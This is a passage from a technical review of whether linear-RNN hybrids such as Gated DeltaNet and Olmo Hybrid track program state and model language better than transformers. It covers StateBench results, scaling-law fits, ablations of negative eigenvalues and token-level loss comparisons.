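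They trained networks of 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, with a separate comparison at each level. The networks learned to predict the text of a problem followed by its correct final state. One version of the transformer had no position encodings, and the other had rotary encodings, a common type that rotates the query and key vectors according to position.

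| Architecture | Constant and reassignment | Increment | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | Learned, but worse as soon as sequences exceed 256 | Does not generalise to longer sequences | Not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | Learned, and holds to about 10 times the training length | Does not generalise reliably | Not fully learned even up to 256 |
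| GDN without negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, but worse as soon as sequences exceed 256 |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | Perfect up to 64,000 | Perfect up to 64,000 | Learned, and holds to about 10 times the training length |

Hybrids of attention and GDN behaved much like the GDN they contained. So recurrent layers already have an advantage over attention on constants and reassignments. Negative eigenvalues made a difference only on swaps. If texts rarely involve swaps, the original GDN might be good enough for most of what a language model has to track.

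The transformers' trouble with constants is not what the theory predicts, since C-RASP includes that whole level. Yang and colleagues got better results from small transformers on such tasks, possibly because they searched widely over settings and random starts and kept the best run. GDN's perfect scores may slightly overstate its ability, because with five candidates to choose from, a network can sometimes rule out the wrong ones without knowing every variable's value.

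### Models trained on ordinary text

Petty and colleagues then tested models that had never trained on StateBench, including the seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. They also pretrained their own smaller models, with 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, on the same kind of text. These models did much worse than the specially trained networks.

Most of the models did well on constants. On reassignments, the two larger models reached only about 90%. All the models became less accurate as texts grew, even within the 8,000 tokens seen in the main phase of training. None was reliable on increments. On swaps, no model did better than guessing at any length. This was true even of Olmo Hybrid, whose recurrent layers have negative eigenvalues and can represent swaps exactly. Ordinary pretraining did not lead it to use this ability on these questions.

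The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. Petty and colleagues wrote each problem in six formats with the same underlying updates:

- integer code
- spreadsheet cells
- painted cubes
- people moving between rooms
- coloured status lights
- "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, in the style of RULER, a benchmark for recall in long texts

Small models were almost perfect on constants in the RULER format and close to guessing when the same constants appeared as spreadsheet instructions. Larger models also handled longer sequences in the RULER format. The reason is unclear, but pretraining data may contain more text resembling that format. The scores reported above are each model's best over the six formats, so one awkward phrasing does not explain the failure on swaps.

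This sensitivity to format is a problem when comparing pretrained models with such a test, because a difference between two models on one format may come from familiarity with the phrasing. Petty and colleagues conclude that researchers should test several formats.

### The strongest models

Petty and colleagues also tested four commercial models released in September 2026 on StateBench: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from a list. All four did well on constants and reassignments. On increments and swaps, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

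Petty and colleagues do not state whether the models could run code or how much they could write before answering, and both affect what the result means. A model that could run code would only have to copy the program into an interpreter, while one that wrote out every step would need a very low error rate. StateBench uses roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, so those inputs contain about 400 to 4,000 assignments. At 99.9% accuracy per step, half of all runs would fail within 700 steps. The models therefore failed at about the lengths one would expect if they tracked the state in writing, carefully but with occasional errors. The same results would be far more impressive if the models had answered without writing anything.

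Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *LEAPS* and did report these settings. They told the models not to rely on code and used medium reasoning effort. The models were slightly older: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In three separate tasks, the models had to work out where certain balls end up after a long series of cup swaps, follow piles of coins as people add, remove and swap coins, and simulate buy and sell orders in a market. On inputs of 512,000 tokens, the models had nearly perfect scores on recall but often did no better than simple guessing strategies on these three tasks. Each task had only 50 problems.

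Yen and colleagues tested open models on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy sometimes rose when they doubled the limit on written reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but doubling it again to 32,000 made little difference. They conclude that more thinking is not enough. However, even 32,000 tokens is only a fraction of the input, and too few for a model to copy out each swap with its result. One Qwen model tried to step through the swaps and ran out of room before it reached an answer. The experiment doesn't show what a model could do with a much higher limit.

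Yen and colleagues also compared how models ranked on different tasks. The rankings were moderately similar across most of the state-tracking tasks, including a realistic one about following changes to code files. The ranking on cup swapping was unlike almost all the others. This could mean that cup swapping requires an ability that the other tasks don't, which would count against using it as the only test. The difference could also be due to the task's difficulty, because when most models score close to guessing, their order is largely noise.

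### How much real code depends on every update

Whether language models need the harder levels depends on what real texts contain. Petty and colleagues approach this through sensitivity, a measure of how many parts of an input affect the output. Amiri and colleagues give the standard definition. For a yes-or-no function $f$ and an input $x$ of $n$ bits,

$$s(f, x) = \text{the number of positions } i \text{ where flipping bit } i \text{ changes } f(x),$$

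and the average sensitivity is the mean of $s(f, x)$ over all inputs of length $n$. For parity it is $n$, and for a function that returns the last bit it is 1. Broadly, the average sensitivity of a word problem grows in proportion to the length if the updates can cycle, as with increments and swaps, and more slowly if they cannot.

Petty and colleagues measure a program's sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. In StateBench, the median is 0.08 for both constants and reassignments, 0.76 for increments and 0.75 for swaps. More sensitive problems were harder for networks that had learned to handle swaps at the training lengths. Ordering the training problems from least to most sensitive made almost no difference, except for a weak improvement in transformers with rotary encodings.

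They then applied the measure to the short Python functions in CRUXEval, following the path each function takes on its given input and unrolling the loops. The results peaked at very low and very high sensitivity, with the rest spread in between. They infer that periodic state tracking is important for understanding natural code.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the mathematical result concerns averages over all inputs as the length grows, and CRUXEval's functions are very short. A single run can also be highly sensitive without any cycles. For example, a loop can check whether every item in a list is valid with the line `ok = ok and valid(item)`. If all the items are valid, changing `ok` to false at any step changes the answer. Yet the loop is at the constant level, because once `ok` becomes false it stays false. StateBench also has constant-level problems with sensitivity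 as high as 0.91.

Code that builds a string one character at a time is also highly sensitive, since every added character appears in the output. Its state never cycles, and it falls outside the four levels because the string can grow without limit. CRUXEval programs use string methods heavily, so some of the sensitive ones are probably of this kind.

Even if the sensitive programs do involve cycles, the measure doesn't distinguish increments from swaps, because their medians are nearly identical. A loop counter that wraps around would be enough to produce a high score. The evidence from CRUXEval therefore supports testing models on more than recall, but gives no particular reason to test them on S5. A more direct method would be to classify the updates in a large body of real programs and count how many rearrange values among five or more variables. Petty and colleagues leave open where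 periodic updates occur in natural data, and how much of the difference between architectures those updates explain.

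## Does better state tracking make a better language model?

Negative eigenvalues let a linear RNN solve long lists of swaps on which it would otherwise do no better than chance, but they do much less for ordinary language modelling. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) added them to language models of 340 million parameters built from DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Kimi Delta Attention. The models got better at retrieving information from their context, but preconditioning, a technique from optimisation that rescales each update, helped more. The preconditioned GDN could have developed negative eigenvalues during training but did not.

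Siems and colleagues had already questioned whether the permutation test carries over to language models. The best evidence that state tracking matters for language comes from Olmo Hybrid, whose recurrent layers can swap two items in their state.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues designed Olmo Hybrid as a near copy of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with GDN layers and keeps full attention in the rest. Both models trained on about six trillion tokens.

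Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on web text. It needed 49% fewer to match Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 19% to 58% fewer on six other benchmarks.

The next table compares their scores at the end of pretraining and again after two shorter stages, one on selected data and one on long texts. Merrill and colleagues did not use the last four benchmarks while developing Olmo 3.

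| Benchmark | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, final base model | Hybrid, final base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Writing code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
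| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| LBPP (Python problems) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

The hybrid is better overall, but its largest and steadiest gains are on multiple-choice exams, which mostly test knowledge. A state-tracking advantage should show most clearly on code, where the hybrid was behind after pretraining and finished ahead on one measure and behind on the other. However, these code benchmarks test writing programs, and Code World Model's training showed that a model can get much better at predicting what code does without getting better at repairing it.

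Besides having different layers, Olmo Hybrid trained on the improved data mixture made for the larger Olmo 3 model, followed a different learning-rate schedule, and has 7.0 billion parameters to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training with the older data, so the data probably don't account for the whole gap.

On RULER, the benchmark for recall in long texts, Olmo 3 was slightly ahead at 4,000 tokens, but at 64,000 the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of that difference arose because Merrill and colleagues also removed the hybrid's position encodings for the long-text stage, but kept Olmo 3's. When they prepared the hybrid the same way as Olmo 3, it scored 76.9.

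A gain on a recall benchmark is surprising for a model with more recurrence. It probably occurs because Olmo 3's short-window layers can't attend to most of a 64,000-token text, while a recurrent layer can carry information forward from the beginning.

### How a small gap in loss becomes a large saving

Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models with identical data and settings, which removes most of the differences between the two large runs. They used seven sizes, from 60 million to one billion parameters, and measured each at five amounts of training text. For each architecture they fitted the formula

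$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the hybrid's $B$ was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The other coefficients did not differ clearly. Because loss falls very slowly as data grows, the transformer would need $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8, times as many tokens to make up for the hybrid's 12% lower $B$ with data alone.

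The main estimate of 1.3 to 1.9 times fewer tokens comes from a second fit that let the exponents vary. The table shows how many tokens each architecture would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the small runs.

| Parameters | Transformer | Hybrid | Saving | 95% range of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 777 billion | 587 billion | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 4.0 |
| 3 billion | 90 billion | 57 billion | 1.6 times | 1.1 to 2.5 |
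| 7 billion | 35 billion | 21 billion | 1.7 times | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.9 times | 0.7 to 5.8 |

Only the range for three billion parameters excludes 1 (no saving), so these data are not enough to show that the saving grows with size. The target is also easy for a large model. A seven-billion-parameter transformer would reach it after 35 billion tokens, less than 1% of a real training run. The full-size run is better evidence, and its result agrees fairly well, since using 35% fewer tokens is a saving of about 1.5 times.

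### Why expressive power might help with ordinary text

It isn't obvious why tracking swaps should help a model answer exam questions. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on a theory that Michaud and colleagues published in 2023. In that theory, predicting text consists of many separate tasks, a few of which come up far more often than the rest. A model learns a task once it has seen enough examples of it. Loss falls smoothly during training because the model learns rarer and rarer tasks.

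Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture can't express some share $\epsilon$ of these tasks. A transformer that can't represent swaps of any length can still memorise the common cases, but this takes more examples, $T'$ instead of $T$. If it eventually does as well on these tasks as on the others, then

$$B \propto (1 - \epsilon)\,T^{\beta} + \epsilon\,T'^{\beta}.$$

A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\epsilon$ and therefore a smaller $B$, which is the coefficient that differed in their experiments.

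The formula gives an estimate of how common the inexpressible tasks would have to be to produce the measured ratio of 1.13. Suppose the hybrid can express every task, and the transformer needs 100 times as many examples for each task it can't express. With $\beta = 0.22$, those tasks raise the transformer's $B$ by a factor of $1 + 1.75\epsilon$, so their share $\epsilon$ must be nearly 8%, or about one task in thirteen. If the transformer needs 1,000 times as many examples, the share is still almost 4%.

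Swaps among five or more things probably don't make up that much of ordinary text. Easier kinds of state tracking might, because programs often reassign variables and characters in stories often move from place to place. The theory therefore depends on a broad set of tasks that transformers learn slowly, and permutation composition would be only a small part of that set.

Merrill and colleagues also suggest that a hybrid needs fewer parameters for hard tasks and so has more left for unrelated ones, which could explain the gains on exams. But their measurements showed no clear saving in parameters, and they conclude that the version of the theory in which a hybrid saves only data fits best. They describe the theory as a plausible explanation and warn against relying on its exact numbers.

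### Taking the swap away

If the hybrid's advantage comes from tracking swaps, removing negative eigenvalues should reduce that advantage. In small networks tested on programs with 128 updates, removing them reduced a hybrid's accuracy from 100% to 36%. Merrill and colleagues made the same change in language models. The table gives the average loss on mathematics, code and question answering in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column shows results with Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, in place of GDN.

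| Parameters | Transformer | GDN hybrid, can swap | GDN hybrid, cannot swap | Mamba-2 hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.077 | 1.086 | 1.130 |
| 100 million | 1.037 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 1.012 |
| 190 million | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.921 |
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.799 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 600 million | 0.781 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.772 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.732 |
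| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.698 |

Both GDN hybrids beat the transformer at every size. The hybrid that can swap beats the one that can't at four of the seven sizes, and the gap between them is usually less than 0.01. Among models with no attention, the version that can't swap is better at six of the seven sizes. So the hybrids' advantage over the transformer at these sizes does not come from the ability to swap.

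Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They point out that GDN might have expressive advantages over transformers even without negative eigenvalues, which would fit this version's lead over transformers on StateBench's constants and reassignments. But Olmo Hybrid did no better than guessing on StateBench's swaps in any of six question formats, so an ability to track swaps seems unlikely to explain its lead on MMLU.

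The Mamba-2 column fits the theory better. Mamba-2 can't track permutations, and its hybrid did worse than the GDN hybrid at nearly every size. But the swap can't be the reason, because the GDN hybrid without it also did better than the Mamba-2 hybrid. Another difference is that Mamba-2 fades everything in its hidden state by the same factor, while GDN can erase what it has stored under one key and leave the rest alone.

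A comparison of 72 models also suggests that selective forgetting matters more than swapping. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of linear RNN, both without attention and with 3 to 24 recurrent layers per attention layer. Half of the models had 340 million parameters and half had 1.3 billion. HGRN2, one of the six, fades each row of its stored table by a separate factor between 0 and 1. These updates commute, so HGRN2 can't swap anything.

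At 1.3 billion parameters, the best HGRN2 hybrid and the best GDN hybrid both averaged 56.5% on six language benchmarks, and the transformer averaged 54.8%. At the smaller size, HGRN2 averaged 45.6% and GDN averaged 44.2%. The comparison slightly favors the hybrids over the transformer, because Wang and colleagues report the best of several ratios for each hybrid design.

The amount of attention hardly affected the average language scores, which ranged from 47.2% to 48.0% across the ratios, but it had a large effect on recall. The average RULER score was 0.26 without attention and 0.40 with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. Ordinary language benchmarks therefore can't show whether a model is good at recall, and they may be just as insensitive to state tracking.

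Wang and colleagues did not test permutations, but RULER includes a variable-tracking task, in which a model has to find all the variables that received the same value through a chain of assignments. Every model did badly on it. The best GDN hybrid scored 0.02 and the transformer 0.07. The highest score, 0.23, came from a hybrid using gated linear attention, another design that only fades its rows. These models were trained on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so their low scores are weak evidence about how larger models would do.

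The later *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separately controls how much a layer erases from memory and how much it writes. This raised the average score on a set of language benchmarks from 52.1 to 53.1 in models without attention, and from 52.3 to 54.0 in hybrids.

### Which words the hybrid predicts better

Average scores can hide where an advantage comes from. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave the finished Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same samples of prose, Python, HTML, and LaTeX, and compared the probability that each model assigned to every token. On average, the hybrid gave the correct next token about 3% more probability.

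| Tokens | Hybrid's lead (difference in loss, in nats) | Extra probability |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.032 | 3.2% |
| Content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) | 0.038 | 3.9% |
| Function words (such as "the", "of" and "she") | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| Last word of a five-token phrase that already occurred | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The lead almost disappears on repeated phrases, where a model only needs to look up how the phrase continued last time. It is also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones in all seven kinds of text. A closing bracket must match an earlier opening bracket, which attention can find. These results fit the idea that attention already handles lookups well and that recurrent layers help with something else.

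Li and Merrill suggest that this something else is tracking the state of a discourse. If a book in a story changes hands and ends up with Mary, a model that tracks who has it can better predict what Mary does next. Li and Merrill call this explanation speculative, and most of their evidence does not distinguish it from others.

When they adjusted for word frequency, word difficulty and other factors, the difference between content and function words shrank from 0.015 to 0.003. All the factors together explained only 0.2% of the variation from token to token. They also prove that having few possible words limits how much knowing more about the context can help. But even with only two possible words, that limit is 0.69 nats, about twenty times the hybrid's average lead, so it can't explain why the lead is smaller on function words.

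Li and Merrill also wrote test passages. In one kind, two people of different genders have different roles, and after 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler the model must choose the pronoun for the person in one of the roles. In another, two people have different attributes, and the model must name the one with a given attribute. The hybrid did better than the transformer on both, and on the second it stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some. In a third kind, the model must supply a closing bracket, and the transformer did better at every distance.

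Li and Merrill call the second test entity tracking, but nothing in either passage changes after the text introduces it. Each answer depends on one earlier sentence, so both tests measure recall under distraction, and attention should in theory do well on them. A test of state tracking would move the attribute from one person to another before asking about it. The hybrid's advantage on pronouns did not carry over to natural text, where pronouns were among the words on which it gained least.

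The same pattern appears in models that can't track permutations. Li and Merrill repeated the analysis on a transformer and a Mamba-2 hybrid from NVIDIA, each with about eight billion parameters. Again the hybrid led more on content words than on function words, more on opening brackets than on closing ones, and hardly at all on long repeated phrases. The recurrent layers' contribution to these predictions therefore doesn't require the ability to track permutations.

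### Hybrids in use

Companies have adopted hybrids although this question is still open. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear combine attention with GDN-style layers, but Merrill and colleagues note that none of the three uses negative eigenvalues. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-H1 use Mamba-2. None of these recurrent layers can perform a swap directly, so the success of these models shows that a hybrid can be a strong language model without that ability.

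The scores of Falcon-H1 and Kimi Linear do not show how much they might gain from better state tracking, because the models differ in too many other ways. Falcon-H1, with seven billion parameters, beats Olmo Hybrid on mathematics by 65.7 to 55.1 and on code by 45.3 to 32.4, but it was trained on twice as many tokens. Kimi Linear scored 68.5 on mathematics after training on about as many tokens as Olmo Hybrid, but it has 48 billion parameters, of which it uses three billion at a time, and was trained on different data.

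Hybrids are also cheaper to run, which gives companies a separate reason to use them. Because recurrent layers need less memory on long texts, the same hardware can handle more texts at once. Merrill and colleagues calculated the GPU time needed to generate the text for a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. With texts of 8,000 tokens, Olmo 3 would need 9,100 GPU-hours and Olmo Hybrid 2,200. With texts of 32,000 tokens, Olmo 3 would need 73,800 and Olmo Hybrid 44,200.

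The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless Merrill and colleagues turned off a standard optimisation in the software that runs it, but doing so lost much of the speed gain. Transformers' scores were less affected. Storing the hidden state as 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers restored the hybrid's scores to a similar level with the optimisation on. Merrill and colleagues suspect that small rounding differences build up from one recurrent update to the next, much as errors did in the linear RNNs that Chung and colleagues studied.

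The hybrid's early lead also did not last through every later stage of training. After Merrill and colleagues trained both models to reason at length, the hybrid scored higher on MMLU, 80.5 to 74.9, but lower on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 66.2 to 69.6. A later version of the hybrid that answers without long reasoning scored 10.1 on the same competition, against 23.5 for its Olmo 3 counterpart. Merrill and colleagues had reused training data developed for Olmo 3, and they expect that data adapted to the hybrid would help.
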